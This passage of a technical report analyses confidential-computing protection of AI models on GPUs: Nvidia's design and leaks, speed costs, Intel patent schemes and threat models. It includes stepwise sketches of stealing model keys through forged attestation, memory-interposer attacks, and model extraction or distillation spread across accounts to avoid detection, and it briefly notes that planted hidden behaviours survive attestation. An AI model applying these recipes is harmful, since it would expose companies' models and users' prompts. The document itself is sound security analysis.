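| Programs, weights and prompts | encryption and keys observed | unknown |

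The most serious of these weaknesses is the exposed pointers in the queue of management requests, described earlier. To change them, an attacker first has to find the queue in memory. This is easy because the queue has a table of addresses whose first entry is the table's own address. An attacker can check whether the value at the start of each 4,096-byte page equals the page's address. The test virtual machine had 64 gigabytes of memory, so this takes about 17 million comparisons, which a computer can do quickly.

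The timing leak is much weaker. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 small transfers over the life of a virtual machine. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so an observer could tell large transfers from small ones but learned nothing about their contents.

An attacker might also forge the signal that a memory wipe has finished, and the driver could then treat memory as clean before the GPU has cleared it. The damage would probably stay within one customer's virtual machine, since SEC2 can reset the GPU, delete the session keys and wipe the memory before anyone else can see it. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, which may be why these signals have no protection.

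Gu and colleagues did not extract a weight or a prompt in any of these cases. But they could examine the path that carries weights and prompts least, because it runs through Nvidia's closed-source CUDA software. They saw which keys the software fetched and when it called the encryption library, and inferred the rest. Steps 2 to 5 in the account of the block of weights are therefore well supported but not fully verified.

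Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to Nvidia's product security team but don't mention a reply or a fix. Newer drivers reserve two keys for memory wiping. One is not yet used, and Gu and colleagues suspect that Nvidia may eventually use it to encrypt the commands. Direct access could remove several of the other leaks, because the queues would no longer have to be in memory that the host can read.

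### Other makers

Intel and AMD matter mainly for their CPUs, which run the confidential virtual machines that Nvidia's mode relies on. Intel's documentation for checking confidential AI workloads covers Nvidia's GPUs, and Intel's Protected Xe Path works only on integrated graphics. AMD advertises trusted firmware, secure sharing and encrypted GPU communication for its Instinct MI350 accelerators. Those features overlap with Nvidia's, but a customer would need to know whether they connect to a confidential virtual machine and which traffic they encrypt.

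Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs. In November 2025, it announced Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on TPUs inside what it calls Titanium Intelligence Enclaves. This protects the data of people who use Google's services, but it is not a service that lets customers rent an accelerator and load their own secret models.

### Which ideas in the Intel filings have reached products?

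| Idea in the filings | Closest counterpart on sale | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the GPU's commands with MACs | Nvidia's signed and encrypted commands | Nvidia checks commands before running them |
| Keys that depend on the firmware | Nvidia's attestation key | close match |
| Encrypting pages that leave GPU memory | Nvidia's encrypted paging | software encrypts on the CPU side, with no chain of MAC pages |
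| Encryption engine on the memory path | RTX PRO 6000, and memory encryption in CPUs | no key domains shared by several accelerators |
| Protected media | Protected Xe Path | one session, integrated graphics only |
| Wrapping a model's key for one GPU engine | none found | the virtual machine receives the key |
| Keeping a session through a firmware update | none found | new firmware requires a reset, which destroys the keys |
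| Encryption engine in every lane | none found | customers get whole GPUs |
| Separate encryption for each object | none found | all data in the protected region has the same protection |
| Hardware latches and elected managers | none found | the host assigns GPUs, and the GPU wipes its memory between customers |

The closest match is in key derivation. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 combines a secret fused into the chip with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its evidence. Zage and colleagues describe the same principle. The similarity doesn't show that Nvidia took the idea from Intel, since both could have followed the existing industry standard.

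For commands, Nvidia's design is arguably better than the one in the filings, where the GPU checks a command buffer only after executing it. When Nvidia's driver moves pages, the GPU decrypts a batch of commands into its protected region before running it, so the host can't change the commands between the check and their execution. Before either design, a 2018 research system called Graviton had proposed the general idea of changing a GPU's command processor to support trusted execution, though its designers could test it only in emulation.

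Of the features in the design by Zage and colleagues that Nvidia's GPUs lack, the wrapped key probably matters most for protecting model weights. With Nvidia's GPUs, the customer releases the model's decryption key to the confidential virtual machine, which decrypts the weights and encrypts them again for the GPU. A flaw in the virtual machine's software can expose the whole model before it reaches the GPU. In Zage and colleagues' design, only the GPU engine could unwrap the key, so the virtual machine would handle only encrypted data.

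Of the filings' plans, fine-grained sharing is the least like anything on sale. Intel's engineers wanted to let two customers use different lanes of one core, while Nvidia's confidential mode gives each virtual machine at least one entire GPU. Assigning entire GPUs wastes capacity when models are small, but it avoids most of the leaks between customers that the lane design would have to prevent.

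## How much speed does the protection cost?

Nvidia's confidential mode slows almost everything that crosses into or out of the GPU, including weights, commands and results, but it hardly slows arithmetic on data already in the GPU's memory. A service with suitable software usually loses 1 to 8 per cent of its throughput (the tokens it generates per second), but one with ordinary software can lose a third or more.

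Most of the measurements come from companies that sell confidential computing. The tests compare protected and unprotected runs on the same type of GPU, and the losses below are relative to the unprotected speed. Turning protection on usually also replaces an ordinary virtual machine with a confidential one, so the figures include the effects of protecting both the CPU and the GPU.

### Where the time goes

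Data takes longer to reach the GPU because the CPU encrypts it in software and passes it through a bounce buffer. Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, found that transfer speed to a B300 fell from 55.5 to 11.3 gigabytes per second. Both work for Phala, which sells confidential computing.

The bottleneck is probably the secure channel to the GPU, which handles a program's transfers one at a time. Running several processes in parallel raised the transfer speed to 34 gigabytes per second. The cipher doesn't seem to be the main limit, since transfers slowed by only 3.4 per cent when Yin and Wang disabled the CPU's widest encryption instructions.

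Programs also lose time waiting for copies to finish. Normally they can do other work during a copy, but in confidential mode they often can't. This matters most after each token, when the serving software reads the result back from the GPU. The token is only a few bytes, but the software can't prepare the next step until it arrives, so the GPU sits idle.

Starting a GPU program takes longer too, because each command crosses an encrypted channel. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that this took 15.7 microseconds on a B200 instead of 3.45. In one test, a model with nine billion weights needed about 185 commands to generate one token for each of eight users. At 12.25 extra microseconds each, those commands would add 2.27 milliseconds. The measured time rose by 2.28 milliseconds, from 4.51 to 6.79.

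Software can avoid most of this delay by recording a sequence of commands as a CUDA graph, which the CPU then starts with a single command. In a synthetic test, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long without a graph, but only 1.04 times as long with one.

Yin and Wang explain a similar slowdown differently. They profiled a larger model in the same serving program, vLLM, and traced nearly all the lost time to small copies, because the software allocated new memory for each one. Each copy took 1.39 milliseconds instead of 0.03. The teams used different GPUs and batch sizes (the number of requests the GPU handles together), so each explanation may be right for its own test. Either way, software that transfers data between the CPU and GPU less often should lose less time.

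Encryption further slows a model spread over several GPUs, because the GPUs exchange partial results for every token. Asad and Grunseid found that encryption reduced the bandwidth between B200s by 10 to 18 per cent and increased the time for small writes from 3.7 to 14.5 microseconds.

Encryption may not be the main reason for that delay. In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026), Verma and Drean of Tinfoil, another seller, report an extra 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on B300s. They found almost the same delay on H200s, whose links carry plaintext even in confidential mode, and attribute it to set-up work in Nvidia's firmware. On Blackwell, confidential mode also stops the switches between GPUs from adding up partial results, so the GPUs must do it themselves.

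### Estimating the cost of a transfer

Suppose a company runs the 140-gigabyte model from the earlier example on one B300, which can hold all of it. Dividing the model's size by Yin and Wang's transfer speeds gives the loading times.

Between a user's messages, the company may also move the KV cache, the working record of the conversation, to the CPU's memory. For a model of this size, the cache for 32,000 tokens takes up 10.7 gigabytes, according to *SAGA* (2026).

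Reading a new prompt of 1,000 tokens takes about two operations per weight per token, or 140 trillion operations for a model with 70 billion weights. Yin and Wang measured about 1,574 trillion operations per second without protection and 1,570 trillion with it.

| Job | Unprotected | Protected | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load 140 GB of weights | 2.5 s | 12.4 s | 9.9 s |
| Bring back 10.7 GB of cached conversation | 0.19 s | 0.95 s | 0.76 s |
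| Do the arithmetic for a 1,000-token prompt | 0.0890 s | 0.0892 s | 0.0002 s |

With protection on, transfers take about five times as long, while the arithmetic takes about 0.2 per cent longer. Ten extra seconds hardly matter when a service loads its model once a week. But if it has to reload a long conversation before each answer, users wait an extra three-quarters of a second every time.

Long documents make the imbalance worse. *Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) gives the example of asking a model with 405 billion weights a short question about a 65,000-token document. The GPU has to receive 33 gigabytes of cached data but does only 13 milliseconds of arithmetic. At the B300 speeds, the transfer would take 0.6 seconds without protection and 2.9 seconds with it.

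Real software can be much slower than these estimates. On a protected B300, vLLM's default loader took 287 seconds to load a 63-gigabyte model, although the transfer alone should take less than six seconds. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds with a loader that used several secure sessions at once. Both times come from confidential mode, so the difference, which they call a 34-fold slowdown, shows how inefficient the default loader was, not how much protection slows loading.

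In another test, a service reloaded 1.2 gigabytes of cached conversation per request. Protection raised the delay before the first token from 405 to 935 milliseconds, far more than the estimated increase of about 84 milliseconds. Turning off a vLLM feature that overlaps copying with other work cut the delay to 413 milliseconds. That feature normally saves time, but in confidential mode the copies queue behind one another.

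### Results on B200 GPUs

Asad and Grunseid ran detailed tests on a server with eight B200s and Intel TDX. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential computing and benefits if the slowdown looks small, though they also report some large ones.

| Model | GPUs | Serving software | Requests at once | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | standard SGLang | 16 to 64 | 34.4–38.9% |
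| Qwen3.5-9B | 1 | vLLM with CUDA graphs | 8 | 33.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super-120B | 1 | standard SGLang, no overlap | 16 to 64 | 1.7–2.8% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | patched SGLang | 1 to 32 | under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 4 | patched SGLang | 32 | 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8 | patched SGLang | 32 | 2.8–3.6% |

The patch moves the wait for each token to a separate thread, so the main program can prepare the next step. Without it, protection cut the share of time the GPU was busy from 74 to 57 per cent in the Qwen3-8B test with 64 requests. Nemotron lost little speed even without the patch, because its design already prevents SGLang from overlapping the steps. The largest inference loss was 48 per cent of throughput, when Qwen3.5-9B ran without CUDA graphs.

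The slowdown also depended on answer length. With eight GPUs and 32 requests, MiniMax-M2.7 lost 14.4 per cent of its speed when answers were 256 tokens long, compared with about 3 per cent at 2,048 tokens. The GPUs exchange the most data while processing the prompt, and a longer answer spreads the resulting delay over more tokens.

Small differences between these results may be noise. Single runs of the eight-GPU test with the same settings gave losses of 4.8 and 1.1 per cent. The range in the table comes from two sessions, each with five repeats.

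On eight B200s, each training step of a 41-billion-weight model took 13 per cent longer with 16-bit numbers and 24 per cent longer with 8-bit numbers. A second model, with about 43 billion weights, took 11 per cent longer.

Verma and Drean found larger slowdowns in training with different software. On eight B300s, throughput fell by 21 per cent when they trained all the weights of Llama 3.3 70B, and by 30 per cent when they trained only a small set of added weights, which involves less computation between the delays. Protected training has still improved a great deal since *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), where steps on four GPUs took an average of 8.68 times as long as they did without protection.

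### Results from other teams

Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) tested EnclaveX, a system that adds checks on individual programs inside a confidential virtual machine. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on an H200 with Intel TDX, in batches of 1 to 64 requests with 128 input and 128 output tokens each. EnclaveX itself caused no measurable slowdown. Its attestation added about 0.015 seconds to the 1.16 seconds needed for the CPU and GPU, and a service normally attests only at start-up.

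With the underlying confidential mode, however, tokens took 35 to 74 per cent longer than on an unprotected virtual machine, with the greatest delays at small batch sizes. The team puts the throughput overhead at 35 to 63 per cent, but this fits the token times only if they divided the drop in speed by the protected speed. Relative to the unprotected speed, the drop would be about 26 to 39 per cent. Some of the team work for Scontain, whose SCONE software EnclaveX uses.

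In *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Chrapek, Copik and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured a much smaller loss with a model of similar size. They ran Llama 2 7B in vLLM on protected and unprotected H100 machines rented from Microsoft. Protection reduced throughput by 4.4 to 7.5 per cent, and the loss shrank with larger batches and longer prompts. EnclaveX's loss may be larger partly because its faster GPU and eight-bit weights shorten each step, so a fixed delay takes up a larger share of it.

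Chrapek and colleagues cite a limit of 3 gigabytes per second for data transfers between servers in confidential mode, compared with 40 without it, because network cards can't access GPU memory directly in that mode.

Protection can also make a service reach full capacity sooner. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested a cloud H100 for Mozilla's Anonym. Protection reduced throughput by 15 per cent for Mistral-7B and 17 per cent for Qwen3-30B. (They report 17.7 and 21.1 per cent because they divide by the protected speed.) With 32 simultaneous requests to Qwen3-30B, protection raised the median wait for the first token from 2.9 to 20.8 seconds, because only the protected GPU had reached its limit. They suggest reserving 15 to 25 per cent extra capacity as a starting point.

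Services that switch between models lose more speed. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), a study from the University of Murcia and IBM Research, tested three models taking turns on one H100. Protection reduced throughput by about 31 to 41 per cent, mainly because each model took longer to load.

Protection slowed models even more in early tests when they didn't fit in GPU memory. Tan, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *PipeLLM*, ran a 132-gigabyte model on an 80-gigabyte H100, which had to keep fetching weights from the CPU's memory, and throughput fell by up to 88.2 per cent. They kept losses below 19.6 per cent across their tests by predicting which data the GPU would need and encrypting it in advance.

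### Nvidia's 98 per cent

Nvidia advertises inference at up to 98 per cent of the unprotected speed. In its own test of Qwen3.5-397B on B300s, it reported losses of 1.0 to 7.5 per cent across 14 combinations of load and prompt length. The average loss was 3.9 per cent, and only two combinations reached the advertised 98 per cent. Nvidia also recorded the delay before the first token but left it out of the published table.

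The test used a large model, patched SGLang and answers of 1,024 tokens, all of which suited confidential mode. Verma and Drean got very different results when they ran another large model, Kimi K2.6, on eight B300s in unpatched vLLM. Confidential mode cut throughput by 48 per cent with one short request at a time and by 30 per cent with 32 long ones. They also report that tokens can take as little as 1 per cent longer with Nvidia's optimised TensorRT-LLM.

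| Test | GPU | Workload | Throughput loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | B300 | large model, patched software | 1.0–7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | B300 | large model, unpatched software | 30–48% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | small model, unpatched software | 33–39% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | small model, short prompts | about 26–39% |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | small model, various batches and prompts | 4.4–7.5% |
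| Wang and colleagues | H100 | two models at fixed request rates | 15–17% |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | H100 | three models taking turns | about 31–41% |

Nvidia's figure is therefore realistic for a well-tuned service that keeps its model and cached data on the GPU, but unreliable for a company that uses standard software, answers one request at a time or often changes models. In *Confidential AI Solutions*, Nvidia promises performance comparable to unprotected models on its newer Rubin GPUs too, but all the measurements above come from Hopper and Blackwell.

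### Intel designs without speed measurements

None of these tests used the designs in the Intel filings. K-cipher has estimates for its circuit, but there seem to be no published speed measurements for the following:

- encryption engines in every GPU lane, or a shared engine with key domains
- the chain of MAC pages for data that leaves GPU memory
- command buffers with MACs, sequence numbers and relocation dictionaries
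- encrypted pointers shared by a CPU and a GPU
- hardware latches, elected resource managers and sessions that continue through a firmware update

Nvidia's results suggest that a fixed delay per operation could matter more than the cipher's speed. If each MAC check on a command buffer added 12 microseconds, as each command does on a B200, eight checks would add only 0.1 milliseconds and 185 would add 2.2 milliseconds.

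Encrypting each user's data separately could also be slow. *Here is a GIFT* (2026) describes a system that tracks which user's data is on the GPU. It gives the size of one 13-billion-weight model's KV cache as 400 kilobytes per token, so a 1,000-token prompt would produce 400 megabytes. To avoid encrypting this data when it leaves the GPU for the serving software's memory, the system keeps it in a protected area that the software can't read.

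Smith and colleagues propose splitting a model between the CPU and a separate GPU. Confidential mode would add to the delay this split causes. Yin and Wang found that copying just 32 bytes from a protected B300 took 40 microseconds. If copies in the other direction take as long, a model with 80 layers that sends values to the CPU and back in every layer would spend at least 6.4 milliseconds per step on copying. That is nearly as long as the whole protected step in the nine-billion-weight test. A GPU on the same chip as the CPU might avoid much of this delay.

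## What must be true for the combined scheme to be secure?

Suppose company A rents part of a GPU to run its private model, while company B uses another part of the same chip. Company A has all the protections in the Intel filings. It checks the GPU, sends the model with a wrapped key, and relies on tenant keys, command checks and latches to keep out company B and the cloud provider. Nobody seems to sell this combination. Nvidia's confidential mode depends on most of the same assumptions, although it avoids sharing by giving each virtual machine whole GPUs.

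Company A is relying on eight assumptions:

| Assumption | What relies on it | What an attacker gains if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The device's secret keys stay secret | Attestation and the wrapped model key | The ability to impersonate the GPU and receive the model |
| The firmware has no exploitable flaws | Key management, command checks and the division of the GPU | Use of the keys on a GPU that still passes attestation |
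| The ciphers and random numbers are sound | Encryption, MACs and signatures | Readable data, or changes that nobody detects |
| Memory holds the latest data | Paging, command order and the withdrawal of old policies | A way to make the GPU accept an old model or an expired licence |
| The CPU's TEE works | Preparation of prompts and commands | Prompts in plaintext, and commands that the GPU accepts as genuine |
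| The GPU clears everything between tenants | Latches and reassigned lanes | Prompts or weights left in registers, local memory or caches |
| The measurements are accurate | Attestation | Approval for altered firmware |
| The maker and its suppliers are trustworthy | All of the above | Possibly everything, through a hidden circuit or a signed malicious update |

The combined scheme's security also depends on the CPU. Zage and colleagues treat the operating system and hypervisor as possible attackers but still trust the CPU's hardware and the customer's application. That application computes the MACs for the GPU's commands, so whoever controls it can make the GPU run any command. Nvidia's design depends on the CPU too. Gu and colleagues point out that the confidential virtual machine holds all the sensitive code and data before the GPU does, and has full rights to configure the GPU.

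The assumption about ciphers is weakest for the encryption engines in the lanes. *Differential Cryptanalysis of K-Cipher* describes an attack on the cipher. Iravani and colleagues considered K-cipher for encrypting pointers but chose PRINCEv2, partly because K-cipher has few rounds and lacks the publicly examined safety margins of the PRINCE family.

Smith and colleagues propose securing the supply chain by giving each GPU component a supplier identity. The component keeps a private key in its root of trust, and a radio tag carries the matching public key. A board maker that receives the component scans the tag and has the component prove that it holds the private key. If the proof succeeds, the board maker adds a receipt to the tag on its own product. If it fails, the system raises an alert. The customer receives a chain of receipts from every supplier.

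The board maker can also scan the tag while the component is switched off, but this proves much less, because a counterfeiter could copy the public information on the tag. Even the full check shows only who made a component, so a component with a hidden weakness built in by its supplier would pass.

### From one leaked key to a stolen model

Suppose an administrator at company A's cloud provider has stolen the attestation key from one GPU. Company A has already stored its encrypted 140-gigabyte model with the provider. The theft could go like this:

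1. Company A sends a nonce and asks for evidence. The administrator directs the request to an ordinary computer.
2. The administrator writes a report containing the nonce, the approved measurements and a public key of their own.
3. They sign the report with the stolen key and attach the GPU's genuine certificates.
4. Company A finds that the signature, certificates and measurements are all correct. It wraps the 32-byte content key with the administrator's public key.
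5. The administrator unwraps the content key and decrypts the stored model.

The lane encryption, command checks and latches can't protect the model, because it never reaches a GPU. Tying the evidence to one connection stops a relay but doesn't help here, because the administrator can sign new evidence for any connection.

If company A accepts any genuine GPU with approved firmware, the thief can use a key stolen from any such GPU, not just the one company A rented. Suppose there are 100,000 of them, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leaking its key in a given year. If the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one that year is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63 per cent. Company A could accept only certain GPUs, but it would need a trustworthy list of their identities, and it couldn't rely on the provider for that list because the thief is the provider's administrator.

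Revocation limits the damage once someone discovers the leak. Nvidia's verifier checks with an online service whether each certificate in the GPU's chain is still valid, as Gu and colleagues describe. Revoking the certificate stops the thief from obtaining more models, but re-encrypting company A's model under a new key doesn't help, because the thief already has the weights in plaintext.

In the layered design by Zage and colleagues, a firmware update can also help after a key is stolen. If the update changes the layer that held the stolen key, that layer gets a new key. The old key's certificate still shows the old firmware, so a customer who insists on the new version will reject it. This fails if the thief has the device secret, because they can then calculate the keys for every version.

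### Do the layers reinforce one another?

The word "synergistic" in the filings' title suggests that the parts protect more together than separately. This is true only when an attacker has to defeat more than one of them. In the theft above, encryption did not protect the model once attestation failed, because company A accepted the false evidence and released the decryption key.

A simple calculation shows how much the arrangement matters. Suppose each protection has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, independently of the others. (The percentages are invented.)

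| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Eight protections, where one failure is enough | 1 − 0.99⁸ | 7.7% |
| Two protections, where both must fail | 0.01 × 0.01 | 0.01% |
| The same two, with a 0.5% chance that a part they share fails | 0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0001 | 0.51% |

Sharing one fairly reliable part makes the pair about 50 times as likely to fail.

In the Intel designs, lane encryption can protect data even when the resource manager fails to clear memory. Suppose a bug in the resource manager gives company B a block of memory that still holds company A's weights. If the key manager chooses keys by the requester's credentials, company B's program reads only meaningless data. The registers don't have this second layer of protection if clearing fails.

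When Smith and colleagues split a model between a CPU and a GPU, the resource manager both allocates the hardware and creates the key for the shared memory. If an attacker took over this manager, access control and encryption would therefore fail together.

Gu and colleagues found that one processor in Nvidia's H100, the GSP, both manages the GPU's resources and negotiates the master secret used to derive the session keys, so a flaw in its firmware could put both at risk.

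### Safe separately, unsafe together

Zage and colleagues derive a GPU engine's identity key and its key-encryption key from the same device secret. In one version, a single key both proves the engine's identity and unwraps the customer's content key, which can be dangerous even if nobody steals the key.

RSA, which they suggest for wrapping, shows why. In its simplest form, unwrapping a key and signing a message are the same calculation. Suppose the public exponent is 3, the private exponent is 7, and both sides keep only the remainder after dividing by 33:

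1. Company A wraps the content key, 4, by calculating 4³ = 64, which leaves 31.
2. An attacker sees the 31 and asks the engine to sign it as if it were an ordinary message.
3. The engine calculates 31⁷, which leaves 4, and returns it as the signature.

The attacker now has the content key. Real systems hash and pad a message before signing it, which blocks this simple attack, but separate keys avoid the danger altogether.

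Separate keys for attestation and for unwrapping content keys also limit the damage from a theft. A thief who steals the attestation key can intercept models that customers send in future. If the same key also unwraps content keys, the thief can unwrap every content key they have already recorded as well. Zage and colleagues mention using several device secrets for different parts of the GPU, which would limit the damage further.

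The same kind of problem has occurred in SPDM, the standard that Nvidia's driver and GPU use to agree on their master secret. In one of SPDM's modes, the two devices authenticate each other with a key they already share. According to a research announcement from the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2024), an analysis with the protocol checker Tamarin found a cross-protocol attack that let an attacker on the network completely break authentication in this mode.

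The researchers carried out the attack on SPDM's reference software, and it was rated 9 out of 10 for severity. The standard and the software now include their fix. They also used a highly complex model of the main modes and how they interact to prove that the corrected version of SPDM 1.2 has no such cross-protocol attacks.

That proof covers only SPDM. The Intel scheme would need a similar analysis of how attestation, wrapped keys, command checks and firmware updates work together, and none seems to have been published.

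### What remains exposed if every assumption holds

**Misuse by authorised people.** An employee who is allowed to release the model key can send it to the wrong machine. An engineer can change the serving software so that it copies prompts into an unprotected log. The hardware can't detect that either person is abusing their access. Company A could require two people to approve each key release and each software change.

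Gu and colleagues exclude **denial of service** from the guarantees of confidential computing, because whoever controls the host can stop the service at will. Some protections make sabotage easier. Flipping one bit of an encrypted transfer makes its MAC check fail, which can stop a job. In the version of the Intel design with a self-erasing fuse, an attacker who probed the fuse could permanently stop the GPU from proving its identity.

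**Traffic patterns.** Encryption hides a message's contents but not when it crosses the network or, usually, how long it is. If a medical service answers a question with "yes" or "no", the encrypted answers differ in length by one byte, which is enough to tell them apart. The service can pad its messages to a standard length, which uses some extra bandwidth, but an observer can still see when they cross the network.

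**Harmful behaviour by the model.** A company can use attestation to confirm which version of a model is running, but not whether its answers are true or safe. If someone planted a hidden behaviour during training, the GPU will protect those weights like any others. Abuse is also harder to spot because confidentiality prevents the cloud provider from reading the prompts.

### Copying a model through its answers

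Company A's customers can also learn about its model by asking it questions. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes attacks that recover part of the model itself from those that train a substitute to behave like it.

Recovering part of a model can be cheap. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of attacks on models that companies offer online, describes how researchers recovered the final layer of OpenAI production models for less than $20. This layer turns the model's internal values into a score for each possible next token, and the service returned some information about those scores. The researchers estimated that the same attack on gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000.

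To see how the attack works, suppose a tiny model has two internal values, p and q, and four possible tokens with the scores p, q, p + q and 2p − q. For every prompt, the third score is the sum of the first two, and the fourth is twice the first minus the second. After a few prompts, an attacker can tell that the model has only two internal values and work out how the scores depend on them. The attacker can't tell exactly how the model represents those values, because a different pair could produce the same scores.

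In a 70-billion-weight model with a vocabulary of 130,000 tokens and 8,192 internal values, the final layer has about 1.06 billion weights, or only 1.5 per cent of the total. Company A can make this attack harder by returning text without scores.

An attacker needs only a model's ordinary answers to train a substitute for it. *JudgeStealer* describes an earlier attack called Model Leeching, which collected ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo's answers on one task and used them to train a much smaller model.

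The evidence on how good such copies can be is mixed. One study in *From Models to Services* found that imitation mostly copies a model's style and rarely its factual knowledge or abilities. But *Let Them Steal* (2026) cites work in which a copy outperformed the original on certain benchmarks after the attackers chose their questions carefully. The results probably differ because copying one narrow skill takes far fewer examples than copying general ability. Company A is therefore at greater risk if its model does a single specialised job, such as assessing insurance claims.

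Suppose a competitor wants 100,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each. If company A charges $10 per million tokens, the answers would cost $1,000. The competitor could spread the questions over 100 accounts and 30 days, so that each account sends about 33 a day, which looks like normal use. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) makes the related point that each question may look plausible, so a company has to search for patterns across many requests.

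Researchers have also proposed ways to make copying a model less rewarding. *Let Them Steal* describes a trap for attackers who try to save money by asking only the most informative questions. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) changes how a model's words are chosen, to make its answers less useful for training a copy. Any defence that examines users' questions has to run inside the confidential virtual machine, because elsewhere it would expose the prompts that the encryption protects.

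## Which of these assumptions have attacks broken?

Since 2025, researchers have broken four of the eight assumptions on real servers: that secret keys stay secret, that memory holds the latest data, that the CPU's TEE works, and that measurements are accurate. They have also broken a ninth, that a memory cell keeps the bit stored in it, which the list leaves out because engineers rarely question it.

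Most of these attacks target the CPU or its memory, and none took data from an Nvidia GPU by breaking its confidential mode. An attacker can still steal a customer's model, because the GPU's protection depends on the CPU's.

### Stealing keys from the memory bus

TEE.fail, the October 2025 interposer attack described earlier, broke the assumption about secret keys. The attacker needs equipment costing under $1,000 and physical access to the server, according to The Hacker News (2025).

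The CPU encrypts what it sends to memory, but a given value at a given address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose a program keeps one secret bit at address 4096 and nothing else in that 16-byte block changes. The block has only two possible ciphertexts, and an attacker who has learned which is which can read the bit from then on without the key. The attacker learns nothing this way from a block of random data. Signing keys are a natural target because signing software often handles its secret numbers in small pieces with few possible values.

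TEE.fail extracted keys from Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines with trusted status. AMD's ciphertext hiding did not prevent this because it only stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory, while the interposer reads the bus directly.

A stolen CPU key also defeats the check on an Nvidia GPU, even though the attacker takes no key from the GPU. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, Nvidia's attestation reports are not tied to a particular virtual machine. Suppose company A asks for a confidential virtual machine with an H100:

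1. Company A sends its nonces and asks for evidence from the CPU and the GPU.
2. A dishonest administrator starts an ordinary virtual machine and signs a false CPU report with the stolen key.
3. The administrator gets a genuine report from a different H100 that is in confidential mode.
4. Both reports pass, and company A releases its model's key to the ordinary virtual machine.

The model then runs with no protection. The machine doesn't even need an Intel processor, because company A sees only the signature.

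Tying the GPU's report to one virtual machine would stop the administrator from borrowing the report, but not from stealing the model. The administrator could attach a genuine H100 in confidential mode to the unprotected virtual machine and read the model there before it reached the GPU.

### Making the processor read old data

DDRop, an attack that De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues disclosed in September 2026, exploits missing freshness checks. The attacker controls the server's software and makes one brief visit to install an interposer. This device makes a memory module discard a write and hides the error from the processor. The old data stays in memory and still decrypts correctly.

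Three interposer attacks in about a year show how quickly the method has improved:

| | Battering RAM (2025) | TEE.fail (2025) | DDRop (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR5 | DDR5 |
| Equipment | about $50 | under $1,000 | $159 in parts |
| What the device does | redirects addresses | records traffic | discards writes |
| Processors' protection affected | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel Scalable SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
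| Main result | corrupted or replayed memory | stolen keys | readable memory and forged measurements on TDX |

DDR5's newer command format blocks the address trick in Battering RAM, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). TEE.fail works on DDR5 but has to slow the memory bus, which an operator might notice, while DDRop runs at full speed.

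The most serious results were on TDX. Trusted firmware manages each confidential virtual machine's page tables, which translate its addresses into locations in physical memory. The firmware fills each new table with empty entries. If the interposer discards those writes, the table keeps whatever the attacker left in that memory earlier. The attacker's own virtual machine can then reach any physical address.

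De Meulemeester and colleagues used this access in two ways:

- **Reading a victim's memory.** They overwrote the setting that forbids debugging in another virtual machine. The victim's key encrypts that setting, so the new value decrypts to noise, with a 50 per cent chance of switching debugging on. If attempts are independent, five give a 97 per cent chance of success. The hypervisor can then copy the victim's memory in plaintext and restore the original setting.
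- **Forging a measurement.** They started a virtual machine of their own and replaced its launch measurement with that of an approved program. TDX then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. No guessing was necessary, because the attacker's own key encrypts this data.

TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode stops the attack on the victim's debug setting but not the forged measurement. The forgery is arguably worse for company A, which would send its model to the attacker's virtual machine believing that the machine was running approved software.

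The team told Intel and AMD before publishing. A lasting fix probably needs new hardware, such as the counters described earlier. Zage and colleagues' shared engine would face the same threat if it stored data in ordinary memory modules without the replay checks they mention. An H100's own memory is harder to attack this way because it has no socket for an interposer.

### Attacks through the host's software

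Someone must visit the server to install an interposer. Researchers at ETH Zurich broke AMD's SEV-SNP without an interposer, in an attack called Mior that became public in November 2026. The attacker must control the hypervisor, the BIOS (the server's start-up firmware) and a device on the PCIe bus, such as a graphics card, according to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). An AI server already contains suitable devices, so the attack needs no extra equipment.

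SEV-SNP uses a table to record who owns each page of memory and what the owner may do with it. A security processor on the chip fills in this table when the protection starts. Researchers changed the routing inside the chip so that some of these writes went to a graphics card they controlled. They believe the security processor reads the values back to check them, and the card could return the right ones. Start-up finished without an error, but part of the real table was still blank. The hypervisor could then change the table's protections.

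On an AMD EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 server processor, the team read and changed a confidential virtual machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. They also copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, which then passed as the harmless one. Both attacks worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. The team thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors may also be vulnerable but has not tested them.

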